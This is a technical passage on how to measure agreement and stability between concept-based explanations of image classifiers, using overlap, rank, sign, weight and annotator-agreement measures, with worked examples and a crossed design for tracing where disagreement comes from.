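A model may also misapply concept names that people have chosen. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to describe what varied in 100 generated images of people at work. Crowd workers then marked which images showed each concept, and the researchers compared CLIP's answers with the workers' answers. CLIP was useful for grouping similar concepts but unreliable at deciding which images showed them. An explanation that combines a person's concept names with CLIP's scores could therefore apply a suitable name to images that don't show the concept.

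### Finding the named concepts in the photo

Two readers of the same explanation can see different things in the photo. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people from Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw photos of scenes with explanations for four possible classes. The explanations used 32 concepts for 50 people, 16 for 25 people and 8 for another 25. These 100 people ticked every concept they saw in the photo, which updated the four class scores, and then guessed which class the classifier had predicted. The other 25 people saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

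| Explanation | Labelled concepts recognised | Median time per photo | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column gives the share of photos for which the concepts a participant ticked ranked the right class first. The researchers chose only photos for which the dataset's own labels also ranked it first, so perfect recognition would have scored 100%. In more than a third of cases, then, what participants saw or overlooked changed which class the explanation supported.

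In the golf course example, the photo with a building, sky, a person and a road scored 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 for "street". A reader who overlooks the building leaves out its weight of −1.94, which raises the "golf course" score to 5.72. That reader will expect "golf course" instead of "street" if the building had added more than 0.11 to the "street" score.

Recognition probably does fall between 8 and 32 concepts. If the published standard deviations describe differences between participants, the drop is about 2.3 times its standard error. The drop from 8 to 16 is about 1.3 times its standard error and could be due to chance, as could the small advantage over example images in predicting the class. The recognition figures also don't count false alarms, so someone who ticked every concept would score 100%.

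Some of the "missed" concepts may not be the reader's mistakes, because the study counts recognition as agreement with the dataset's annotators. If an annotator marked a barely visible wall and the reader did not, the reader loses a point, even though another annotator might also have left the wall out. The results therefore mix overlooked objects with disagreements about what counts as present. Outlining each concept in the photo would help separate the two, because the reader could see what the annotator meant.

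Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. That was the longest list they used to test recognition, so the limit doesn't mark a point at which performance collapsed. The participants' preferences give this advice some support. When participants could weigh the length of an explanation against how many predictions it reproduced, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

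## How to score the agreement between explanations

The ADE20k and Pascal explanations of "bedroom" both begin with "bed" and share no other concept. That may be enough agreement for someone who only wants the main reason for a prediction, but not for someone who wants to know everything the classifier uses. Scoring agreement requires deciding whether to compare the set of concepts, their order, their signs or the size of their weights.

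For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned different signs, and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. Sixteen mentioned the order of two particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. All but one said that importance values from different methods aren't directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures for explanations that score input features, such as words or image regions, but the formulas also work for weighted concepts.

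### Shared concepts

The simplest of the six, feature agreement, is the number of shared concepts $r$ divided by the list length $k$. Jaccard overlap also works for lists of different lengths. It divides the number of shared concepts by the number that appear in at least one list:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{r}{|A|+|B|-r}.$$

Each bedroom list has five concepts, so the two contain nine different names and $J=1/9=0.11$. The same calculation for all ten scene classes in Ramaswamy and colleagues' comparison gives:

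| Scene class | Concepts with ADE20k | Concepts with Pascal | Shared | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arena/hockey | 4 | 2 | none | 0 |
| auto-showroom | 5 | 5 | car | 0.11 |
| bedroom | 5 | 5 | bed | 0.11 |
| bow-window | 5 | 5 | windowpane | 0.11 |
| conference room | 5 | 5 | table | 0.11 |
| corn-field | 4 | 5 | sky | 0.13 |
| indoor garage | 5 | 5 | bicycle | 0.11 |
| hardware store | 5 | 5 | box | 0.11 |
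| legislative chamber | 5 | 3 | none | 0 |
| tree farm | 5 | 5 | tree | 0.11 |

The mean is 0.090. Treating "shelf" and "shelves" as the same concept raises the hardware store's score to 2/8 = 0.25 and the mean to 0.104.

Jaccard overlap ignores order, signs and weights. It also depends on the cut-off, since a concept that ranks fifth in one run and sixth in the next counts as missing from the second top five. "Top five" also needs a definition, because it can mean the five largest weights by magnitude, which is how Krishna and colleagues rank, or the five most positive weights. In the 37-concept bedroom explanation, the top five by magnitude are bed, coffee-table, sky, sofa and drinking-glass, while the most positive five are bed, sky, windowpane, blind and fan. The Jaccard overlap between these lists is only 0.25, even though both come from the same explanation.

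A stricter approach counts two explanations as matching only if they contain exactly the same concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* splits the images that show a behaviour into two groups, finds the $K$ most frequent explanations in each, and computes the Jaccard overlap between the two collections. {bed, lamp, blind} and {bed, lamp, curtain} don't match, although they share two of their four concepts. Longer explanations therefore tend to score lower. If each concept had an independent 90% chance of reappearing, a three-concept explanation would reappear intact 73% of the time and an eight-concept one 43%.

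### Correcting for chance

Two lists can also overlap by chance. If each contains $k$ concepts drawn at random from the same $n$, they share $k^2/n$ on average. When 32 concepts are available, random top-five lists share 0.78 concepts on average, and about 60% of pairs share at least one. When 660 are available, the average falls to 0.04, and fewer than 4% of pairs share at least one.

Kuncheva's 2007 index subtracts the expected overlap and rescales the result so that identical lists score 1. In the form given by *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021), it is

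$$I=\frac{r-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n}=\frac{rn-k^2}{k(n-k)} .$$

If two top-five lists share one concept, their score is (32 − 25)/(5 × 27) = 0.05 when 32 concepts are available and (660 − 25)/(5 × 655) = 0.19 when 660 are. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.11 in both cases. A negative score means the lists share fewer concepts than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance matters most when an explanation uses a large part of the concept list. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) proposes, but doesn't test, a scale on which an overlap of 34% to 66% between runs is "moderately reproducible". Two random lists of 16 concepts out of 32 share half their concepts on average, so they would typically earn that label even though their expected score on Kuncheva's index is zero.

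The index requires lists of equal length, which an L1 penalty does not guarantee, and it compares only two runs at a time. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, removed both restrictions. They examined 15 existing measures and found that none met five basic requirements, which include chance correction and a maximum reached only when all the lists are identical. Their own measure starts from the selection frequency $p_f$, the share of $M$ runs in which concept $f$ appears among the top concepts:

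$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1n\sum_f s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{n}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{n}\right)},\qquad s_f^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,p_f(1-p_f),$$

where $\bar k$ is the average list length. The variance $s_f^2$ is zero for a concept that appears in every run or in none, and highest for one that appears in half of them. The denominator is the average variance expected if each run drew its concepts at random.

Suppose ten runs each produce a top five from 32 concepts. "Bed" appears in all ten, "pillow" in nine, "lamp" in eight, "blind" in six, "curtain" in five, and six other concepts in two each. The variances add up to 1.89, so two runs share 5 − 1.89 = 3.11 concepts on average, and $\hat\Phi$ is 0.55. With 660 concepts available, the same frequencies would give 0.62. When all the lists have the same length, $\hat\Phi$ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of runs.

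Ten runs form 45 pairs, but these aren't 45 independent observations, because one odd run affects nine of them. Nogueira and colleagues provide a standard error that accounts for this. For lists of equal length, their formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Phi)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{sd}(q_i)}{\sqrt M\,(1-k/n)},$$

where $q_i$ is the average selection frequency of the concepts in run $i$, and $\mathrm{sd}$ is the standard deviation across runs. If that were 0.08 in the invented example, the standard error would be 0.06 and the 95% interval would run from 0.43 to 0.67.

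There is no agreed threshold for a good score. Nogueira and colleagues adopt a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, whereas Kuncheva suggested that anything above 0.5 was high. The invented score of 0.55 is therefore middling on the first scale and high by Kuncheva's standard. Nogueira and colleagues also repeat a warning that, with so many measures available, researchers are tempted to report whichever one makes their method look most stable. Choosing the measure and the threshold before computing any scores avoids this.

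All of these corrections assume that every concept is equally likely to appear by chance, but a few common concepts, such as "wall" and "floor", could turn up in explanations of many unrelated scenes. A better baseline for the ten classes is to compare each ADE20k list with the Pascal lists of the other nine classes. Only 7 of these 90 mismatched pairs share a concept name, and their mean Jaccard overlap is 0.009. The overlap for matching classes is 0.090, about ten times as high. The two image collections therefore produce very different explanations of the same class, but the concepts they share are specific to that class. This baseline can also be used to detect a procedure that outputs "bed" for every photo, because its mismatched pairs would agree as well as its matched ones.

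### The order of the concepts

Kendall's tau compares the order of the same $m$ concepts in two explanations. It counts the pairs of concepts that both explanations put in the same order, $C$, and those they put in opposite orders, $D$:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

If two neighbours swap places in a list of five, nine of the ten pairs keep their order and Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.8. Krishna and colleagues use pairwise rank agreement, the share of pairs in the same order, which is 0.9 here. It gives the same information as $\tau$, which equals twice that share minus 1. They also use Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks themselves.

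Tau has two drawbacks for top-five lists. Swapping first and second place gives the same score, 0.8, as swapping fourth and fifth, and both explanations must rank the same concepts. The bedroom lists have only "bed" in common, so there is no pair to compare. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) cites both problems as reasons to use rank-biased overlap (RBO) instead. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) proposed RBO for lists such as search results in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*.

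RBO looks at the first concept in each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. At each depth $d$, it computes the agreement $A_d$, the number of shared concepts divided by $d$, and gives less weight to greater depths:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d .$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. With $p=0.9$, each depth gets 90% of the weight of the previous depth.

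The sum is infinite, but an explanation might list only five concepts. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of AI search results, points out that stopping at the fifth gives even identical lists a score of $1-0.9^5=0.41$. The usual remedy assumes that agreement stays at its last observed level, which adds $p^kA_k$ to the score for lists of length $k$. Identical lists then score 1. Swapping the first and second concepts in one list lowers the score to 0.90, while swapping the fourth and fifth instead lowers it to 0.98.

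If the published lists are ordered from largest to smallest weight, "bed" comes first in both bedroom explanations, so the agreements at depths 1 to 5 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. With $p=0.9$, the RBO is 0.32. The conference-room lists also share one concept, "table", but it comes second with ADE20k and fifth with Pascal, so their RBO is 0.13. Jaccard overlap is 0.11 for both scenes. RBO also depends strongly on $p$. With $p=0.5$, which puts most of the weight on the first two concepts, the bedroom score rises to 0.69.

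Krishna and colleagues' rank agreement is much stricter, because it counts only concepts that have the same position in both lists. If two top-five lists differ only because a new concept enters one at the top and pushes the others down by one, they still share four concepts, but their rank agreement is zero. Their RBO is 0.68, and the tau of the four shared concepts is 1.

Tied concepts complicate every measure of order. The bedroom weights are published to one decimal place, and at that precision 34 of the 37 have the same magnitude as at least one other. A program that breaks these ties alphabetically puts the tied concepts in the same order in both explanations, which inflates the agreement score. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same inflation when they broke ties in search results by document number.

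Rank-biased overlap (RBO) has three versions for lists with ties. The first treats tied items as truly sharing a rank. The other two treat a tie as missing information about which item comes first. One of these averages over all possible orders of the tied items and is meant for comparisons with a reference list. The other corrects for the lost information when neither list is the reference, so it suits two runs of the same explainer. Weights that differ by less than the noise between runs are effectively tied too, even if their printed values differ.

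### Signs and weights

Two explanations can list the same concepts in the same order, yet "sofa" may count for "bedroom" in one and against it in the other. Sign agreement is the number of concepts that appear in both top-$k$ lists with the same sign, divided by $k$. A low value can mean that the lists contain different concepts or that they give the same concepts opposite signs. Dividing by the number of shared concepts instead of $k$ isolates the sign differences.

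Cosine similarity, used earlier to compare concept vectors, can also compare the weights $w$ and $w'$ of two explanations. A concept absent from one explanation gets a weight of zero there. The similarity depends on the signs and relative sizes of the weights but not on their overall scale, so doubling every weight does not change it. Because it multiplies the weights, a few large ones can determine the result.

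Three invented pairs of explanations show how far the measures can diverge:

- **Pair 1** uses the concepts from the two bedroom lists. "Bed" has a weight of 4.0 in both explanations. The other four concepts are different in each and have weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.
- **Pair 2** has the same five concepts in both explanations, with magnitudes of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the same order. The second and fourth have opposite signs in the two explanations.
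- **Pair 3** has the same five concepts, all positive. The first explanation has the weights 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second has them in reverse.

| Measure | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | not defined | 1 | −1 |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | 0.32 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Sign agreement | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.94 |

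The explanations in Pair 1 share almost no concepts but have nearly identical weights, because "bed" dominates both. Pair 2 has perfect overlap and identical order but a low cosine similarity. In Pair 3, tau reaches its minimum although the weights are so close that their order hardly matters. Averaging the five measures would hide these differences, so it is better to report the measure that fits the question, or several side by side.

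Some variants of cosine similarity ignore signs. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared feature importances across models trained on tabular data. They multiplied each importance by its feature's average importance, so that unimportant features, which models may rank almost at random, would count less. But they used absolute values, which would give Pair 2 a perfect score of 1.

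Krishna and colleagues' image results show why a report should give more than one measure. They compared LIME and KernelSHAP, which both estimate the importance of image regions by altering the input. The two methods shared 95% of their top regions, but only 82% also had the same sign and rank. For methods that score individual pixels, the rank correlation was as low as 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units explains the gap in agreement, which is plausible, but the pixel comparisons also used different methods.

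Concepts that usually occur together create another problem. When beds and pillows appear in exactly the same probe images, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) have a cosine similarity of zero, although they give every image the same score. Comparing the scores avoids this. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the concept labels across the probe images, the correlation between the scores from the two explanations is

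$$\rho=\frac{w^\top\Sigma\,w'}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}\ \sqrt{w'^\top\Sigma\,w'}} .$$

Here it equals 1. A high $\rho$ with a low cosine similarity means the explanations make the same predictions on these images using different concepts.

TCAV scores call for their own comparison, because they are shares between 0 and 1. *E-TCAV* (2026) compares two layers by choosing a threshold and counting the concepts whose scores are both above it or both not above it. It then averages the result over all thresholds. The layers disagree about a concept only when the threshold falls between its two scores, so the average is

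$$\bar A=1-\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\big|T_c-T'_c\big| ,$$

where $T_c$ and $T'_c$ are concept $c$'s scores at the two layers and $K$ is the number of concepts. The formula has no correction for chance. Two sets of scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 would differ by a third on average and so score 0.67. The same formula can compare two runs at one layer, but the result needs a baseline, such as the agreement after shuffling the concept names in one run.

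A single score for a whole explanation may also hide which concepts are unstable. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) measures how much each concept's importance varies when the method explains the same retinal photo repeatedly. The variation was generally low when the method located concepts with MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. But the most reproducible concept was the optic disc, lesions or blood vessels, depending on the image collection. A doctor who relies on one of these concepts needs that concept's score more than an average over all three.

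### Deciding whether two names match

Every measure so far requires a program to identify when two explanations name the same concept. An exact match is enough when both explanations use one fixed list, but if the names come from different collections, people or models, the choice of matching rule can change the result considerably.

Exact matching misses agreement between similar names. Ramaswamy and colleagues named neurons using both ADE20k and Pascal, which gave 123 pairs of names. Of these, 24 (20%) are identical, and the researchers judged 69 to be very different. The other 30 are similar, including "plane" and "airplane", "plant" and "pottedplant", and "autobus" and "bus". Counting them as agreement raises the total to 54 pairs, or 44%.

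Exact matching can also produce false matches, because one word can have several meanings. A "crane" may be a bird or a machine, and "tank" in the garage explanation is also ambiguous. Two sets of annotators may even apply the same word in the same sense to different objects.

**Word hierarchies** such as WordNet, a database of English words, record that a bed is a kind of furniture and furniture is a kind of artefact. A common similarity score for words $a$ and $b$ uses their closest shared ancestor $c$:

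$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)} .$$

In a simplified hierarchy with "object" at depth 1, "artefact" at 2, "furniture" at 3 and both "bed" and "table" at 4, "bed" and "table" score 6/8 = 0.75. If "bus" is also at depth 4, "bed" and "bus" score 0.5 because their closest shared ancestor is "artefact". False matches therefore typically occur between siblings. With a threshold of 0.7, "bed" and "table" would count as the same concept, although they suggest different rooms.

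A safer rule accepts only synonyms and direct ancestors, so that "potted plant" matches "plant" but "bed" doesn't match "table". Under this rule, "animal" still matches both "dog" and "cat", so an explanation full of general words will agree with almost anything. The program must also choose the right meaning of each word, since the first meaning WordNet lists for the noun "plant" is a factory.

**Text embeddings** represent each name as a vector, and two names match when the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds a threshold. This method handles phrases and unusual wordings that no hierarchy contains. However, it can falsely match words that occur in similar contexts, such as "bed" and "pillow", or even opposites, such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures". In skin images, matching those opposites would count a disagreement about the diagnosis as agreement.

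Two lists of five names form 25 pairs, so if 2% of unrelated pairs exceeded the threshold independently, two lists with nothing in common would have a 40% chance of at least one false match. Matches should also be one to one, as with dictionary entries. Otherwise, "bed frame" and "bedclothes" could both match a single "bed".

The ten scene classes show how loose matching can hide real differences. A rule that matches "floor" with "ground" for the auto-showroom, "chair" with "bench" for the conference room, and "car" with "motorbike" for the garage, as well as "shelf" with "shelves", raises the mean Jaccard overlap from 0.09 to 0.15. But Pascal also has labels for "floor", "chair" and "car", so the Pascal explanations could have used the same words as the ADE20k ones. The fit selected different concepts, and the looser rule treats them as different words for the same concept.

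It makes sense to report the exact-match score first, then list every extra match that a looser rule accepts. The chance baseline has to use the same rule as the score, because a looser rule can raise the baseline too. For example, merging "shelf" and "shelves" creates a new match between the ADE20k hardware store and the Pascal bow-window, which raises the mean overlap of the mismatched pairs from 0.009 to 0.010.

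Some stability measures give partial credit for similar items instead of counting them as full matches. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared six of these with an unadjusted measure on every pair of subsets of seven features. All six differed strongly from the unadjusted measure. The only one of the six without a chance correction also differed strongly from the other five, so measures that give partial credit still need a chance baseline.

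### Agreement between annotators

Chance also inflates agreement between people who mark concepts in photos. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if each person kept the same share of "present" answers but assigned them at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Take an invented case in which two people look for wall sconces in 1,000 photos. Each marks 20 photos, but only five are the same:

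| | Second person: present | Second person: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First person: present | 5 | 15 |
| First person: absent | 15 | 965 |

They agree on 970 photos, or 97%. But two people who each marked a random 2% of the photos would agree on $0.02^2+0.98^2=96.08\%$ of them, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.97-0.9608}{1-0.9608}=0.23 .$$

The low kappa is appropriate, because when one person marks a sconce, the other marks it too only a quarter of the time. For a concept that each person marks in half of the photos, the same 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94.

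When two people mark equally many photos, kappa is identical to Kuncheva's index, with the photos corresponding to the available concepts and the marked photos to the selected ones. If each person marks 20 of 1,000 photos and they have 5 in common, both measures equal (5 × 1,000 − 20²)/(20 × 980) = 0.23. Nogueira and colleagues prove more generally that their measure for many runs equals Fleiss' kappa, an extension of kappa to many raters, when each rater gives yes-or-no answers. Each run of an explainer can thus be treated as a rater, with the concepts it identifies as important counted as yes answers.

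Kappa depends on how common a concept is, so values for different concepts aren't directly comparable. The share of "present" marks that the other person confirms, here 10 of 40, is easier to interpret and worth reporting alongside kappa. For the 82% agreement between workers' labels and species labels in the bird photos, kappa would be (0.82 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.44 if 80% of the labels in each set were "absent", as in the earlier illustration.

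Krippendorff's alpha covers more complicated cases, including several annotators, missing answers and graded ratings. It compares disagreement within items with disagreement across the whole pool of answers:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two answers about the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two answers in the pool. For yes-or-no marks, the distance is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. In the sconce example, $D_o$ is 0.03, $D_e$ is 0.0392 and alpha is 0.24, almost the same as kappa.

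The distance can also reflect how different two names are. Suppose two people name four discovered concepts. They agree on "gull", "wing" and "tail", but one calls the fourth "gull" and the other calls it "bird". If all different names are equally distant, alpha is 0.70. If "gull" and "bird" are half as far apart as every other pair, alpha rises to 0.84. The researcher chooses these distances, so they should be fixed before the naming begins.

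Alpha can skip missing answers, which is reasonable when an annotator never saw the item but misleading when the annotator saw it and couldn't name it. "No name" should therefore count as a separate answer. If we skipped the heatmaps that Hamidi-Haines and colleagues' annotators left unnamed, for example, we would measure agreement only on those that people found easy to interpret.

### Which measure answers which question

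| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Do two explanations list the same concepts? | Jaccard overlap | ignores chance, order, signs and weights |
| Do two lists of equal length overlap more than chance? | Kuncheva's index | assumes that all concepts are equally likely |
| Do many runs select the same concepts? | Nogueira and colleagues' $\hat\Phi$, with its interval | makes the same assumption about chance |
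| Is the overlap specific to this class? | Jaccard overlap compared with that of mismatched classes | needs explanations of several classes |
| Do two explanations rank the same concepts alike? | Kendall's tau | needs identical sets; treats all ranks equally |
| Do the most important concepts agree? | RBO | depends on $p$ and on how ties are handled |
| Do shared concepts count in the same direction? | sign agreement among shared concepts | ignores the size of the weights |
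| Are the weights similar? | cosine similarity | a few large weights can dominate |
| Do different concepts lead to the same scores? | correlation $\rho$ of the scores | holds only for the images used |
| Do differently worded names mean the same thing? | exact match, then a list of looser matches | looser rules can hide real differences |
| Do two people mark the same photos? | Cohen's kappa and the share of confirmed marks | kappa depends on how common the concept is |
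| Do several people agree, with gaps or partly matching names? | Krippendorff's alpha | depends on the chosen distances |

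## How to design a test that finds the source of disagreement

An agreement score measures the size of a disagreement but not its cause. The ADE20k and Pascal explanations of "bedroom" come from different photos, label lists and annotators, and any of these differences could have produced the overlap of only 0.11. To separate the causes, a tester can keep the classifier fixed and use a crossed design, recomputing the explanation for every combination of a few choices.

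### Setting up the runs

1. Fix the classifier, the photo, the layer and the explanation method with its settings.
2. Choose at least two versions of everything under test: the concept list, the probe images, the annotator and the random seed.
3. Run every combination. Two lists, two probe sets, three annotators and ten seeds make 120 runs.
4. For each run, record the top concepts, all the weights and the share of the classifier's predictions that the explanation reproduces. If "bed" isn't on the list, record its weight as unavailable, because a zero would mean that the fit had rejected it.

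The method has to stay fixed because stability depends on it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) scored the stability of heatmaps by their overlap. For the network InceptionV3, the score was 0.777 with one heatmap method and 0.643 with another. For DenseNet201, the scores with the same two methods were 0.699 and 0.690.

The same annotators should label photos from both collections, using the same lists. If one team labels all of ADE20k and another labels all of Pascal, no calculation can separate the effect of the annotators from the effect of the photos. Labelling is the most expensive step, so the test may have to use only a few hundred photos from each collection.

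The probe sets should be drawn independently, because subsamples of one dataset can understate how much results vary. In the hardest setting of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of software agents trained by trial and error, results had a standard deviation of 0.36 across independent batches of training data but only 0.18 across subsamples of one batch. Three of 10 runs failed badly with independent batches, while none of 24 did with subsamples. Using two random halves of ADE20k as probe sets would similarly hide any effect of the scenes typical of that dataset.

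"The seed" may also cover several sources of randomness, such as the split of the probe images, the draw of reference images and the starting values of the fit. Each needs its own seed so that the test can separate their effects. Running the same seeds twice is a quick check, since any difference between the results comes from randomness the seeds don't control. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, which studies a method that scores input features. One of the method's internal seeds had no effect in their setting, so they could not attribute all the variation to the samples they had deliberately redrawn.

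### Dividing the variance

Suppose a tester has one annotator, two concept lists and two probe sets, and runs several seeds for each combination. The average weights of "bed" are invented:

| | Probe set A | Probe set B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| List 2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.35 |

Within each combination, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds. The weight in one run is then a sum of effects:

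$$w_{lps}=\mu+L_l+P_p+(LP)_{lp}+e_{lps},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $L_l$ the effect of list $l$, $P_p$ the effect of probe set $p$, and $e_{lps}$ the variation due to seed $s$. The interaction $(LP)_{lp}$ is whatever a particular combination adds beyond its two separate effects.

The averages for the two probe sets lie 1.45 above and below the overall average of 2.35, so the probe images contribute a variance of 1.45² = 2.10. The averages for the two lists lie 0.15 above and below it, so the lists contribute 0.15² = 0.0225. For list 1 with probe set A, adding the separate effects to the overall average gives 2.35 + 0.15 + 1.45 = 3.95. The actual average is 4.0, so the interaction is 0.05. The interaction has the same size in the other three combinations.

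| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probe images | 2.1025 | 94.8% |
| Seeds | 0.0900 | 4.1% |
| Concept lists | 0.0225 | 1.0% |
| Interaction of list and probe images | 0.0025 | 0.1% |

Someone who varied only the seed, with list 1 and probe set A, would have seen weights of about 4.0 ± 0.3 and called the explanation stable. More seeds would not have revealed that switching to the other probe set cuts the weight to a quarter.

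The table does not account for the noise that the seeds add to the four averages. With five seeds per combination, the difference of 0.3 between the lists has a standard error of 0.13, so it is probably real. The interaction is too small to distinguish from zero. Subtracting the expected noise before computing the shares keeps every source from looking slightly larger than it is.

The shares describe these two probe sets and give little information about a third. If the two sets are a random sample from many possible sets, the estimated standard deviation between sets is 2.9/√2 = 2.05. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for this standard deviation runs from 0.9 to 65. With ten sets and the same estimate, it would run from 1.4 to 3.7.

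Adding probe sets therefore reduces the error more here than adding seeds. To estimate the average weight of "bed" across possible probe sets, a tester could run 50 seeds on each of two sets, which would give a standard error of about 1.45. Running one seed on each of ten sets would lower it to 0.65 with a tenth of the runs.

### Why the choices have to be crossed

Changing one thing at a time takes fewer runs but can miss the combination that causes the trouble. Take the earlier example in which "bed" had a weight of 4 and "pillow" 0.5. Suppose these weights are the same with both probe sets, but pillows are a good clue to beds only in set A. When "bed" leaves the list, "pillow" takes over 0.7 of its weight in set A and, say, 0.1 in set B:

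| Weight of "pillow" | Probe set A | Probe set B |
|---|---|---|
| "Bed" on the list | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Bed" missing | 3.3 | 0.9 |

A tester who starts with the full list and set B would find that changing the probe set has no effect and changing the list adds only 0.4. The weight of 3.3 appears only when both change. In the crossed design, the interaction accounts for 26% of the variance between the four averages, so the tester cannot judge the effect of the list separately from that of the probe images.

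The tester can also use the same runs to compare whole lists of concepts, by grouping pairs of runs according to what differs between them and averaging the Jaccard overlap in each group. If pairs that differ only in their seed have an overlap of 0.8, and pairs that differ only in their probe images have 0.15, the probe images are the main source of disagreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) takes a similar approach to circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. It measures how much circuits vary when the data is resampled separately from how much they vary when the settings change. This is useful because a larger sample can reduce the variation from resampling, while variation from the settings requires a decision about which setting is right.

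### How often a concept is selected

Selection frequency, the share of runs in which a concept appears among the top concepts, is easier to explain to a reader than a variance. With $M$ independent runs and a true frequency of $p$, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}.$$

If a concept's true frequency is 0.5, the standard error of its measured frequency is 0.16 with 10 runs, 0.10 with 25 and 0.05 with 100. A concept that appears in 5 of 10 runs could plausibly have a true frequency anywhere between 0.24 and 0.76. Ten runs are enough to detect that an explanation is very unstable, but not to rank "lamp" at 0.6 above "blind" at 0.5.

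The formula fails when the observed frequency is 0 or 1, because it then gives an error of zero. A concept's absence from ten runs doesn't show that it never appears, since a concept with a true frequency of 0.26 has a 5% chance of being absent from all ten.

The formula also requires the runs to be independent. Suppose "lamp" appears in all 50 runs with ADE20k and in none of 50 runs with Pascal. Its overall frequency is 0.5, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.05. But the 100 runs use only two probe sets, and treating those as the sample raises the standard error to 0.5. Reporting the two frequencies, 1 and 0, would be clearer than reporting their average.

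A frequency near 0.5 can also come from the cut-off, if "blind" and "curtain" alternate between fifth and sixth place. The recorded weights distinguish this case from one in which a concept's weight drops sharply.

### Baselines for comparison

A method can give repeatable results that have little to do with the classifier. Three baselines help to detect this.

**Random concepts** show how often an irrelevant concept would be selected. If each run picked its top five at random from 32 concepts, each concept's expected frequency would be about 0.16, so a frequency of 0.20 in 100 runs would be consistent with chance. With 660 concepts, the expected frequency is below 0.01, and 0.20 would be well above chance. For TCAV, the equivalent is the spread of scores from random picture sets, not just the 0.5 that Wenkmann and Garreau give as the expected score of a random direction.

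**Shuffled labels** break the link between the concepts and the classifier's predictions. The tester gives each probe image all the concept labels of another image, chosen at random, and refits the explanation. Beds and pillows still occur together as often as before, but neither has any true relation to "bedroom". If "bed" had no relation to the prediction, its real weight would exceed its weight in all of 99 shuffles only 1% of the time. Shuffling each concept separately would be a worse baseline, because it would also remove the correlations between concepts that make weights unstable.

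**A randomised model** is a copy of the classifier with random weights in place of the learned ones. If its explanations name the same concepts as the real classifier's, those concepts probably come from the images or the explanation method. Some overlap is likely, since even random layers respond to colour and brightness, which could be enough to identify "sky". An untrained network may also assign nearly every photo to one class, so it is better to fit the explanation to the class score than to the predicted class.

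Hwang and colleagues built baselines for measuring disagreement. For rankings, they randomly disturbed one shared order by varying amounts and measured how far apart the results were on average. They counted two real explanations as disagreeing if the distance between them exceeded the lowest of these averages. They describe the averages as a reference scale, since exceeding them doesn't prove statistical significance or practical harm.

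### What an average over images hides

A tester will usually want to repeat the procedure on many photos, chosen before seeing any explanations. The average can then look reassuring even if some of the explanations are useless. Suppose 90 of 100 photos get the same top five concepts in every run, while the other ten get entirely different ones each time. The mean Jaccard overlap is 0.90, the same as if every photo had one of its five concepts replaced in 30% of the comparisons. But a user with one of the ten unstable photos is much worse off than any user in the second case.

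It therefore makes sense to publish the distribution of scores across photos and the share below a limit set in advance. Hwang and colleagues explain each input five times, which gives ten pairs of explanations, and similarly report the percentage of pairs whose disagreement exceeds the baseline.

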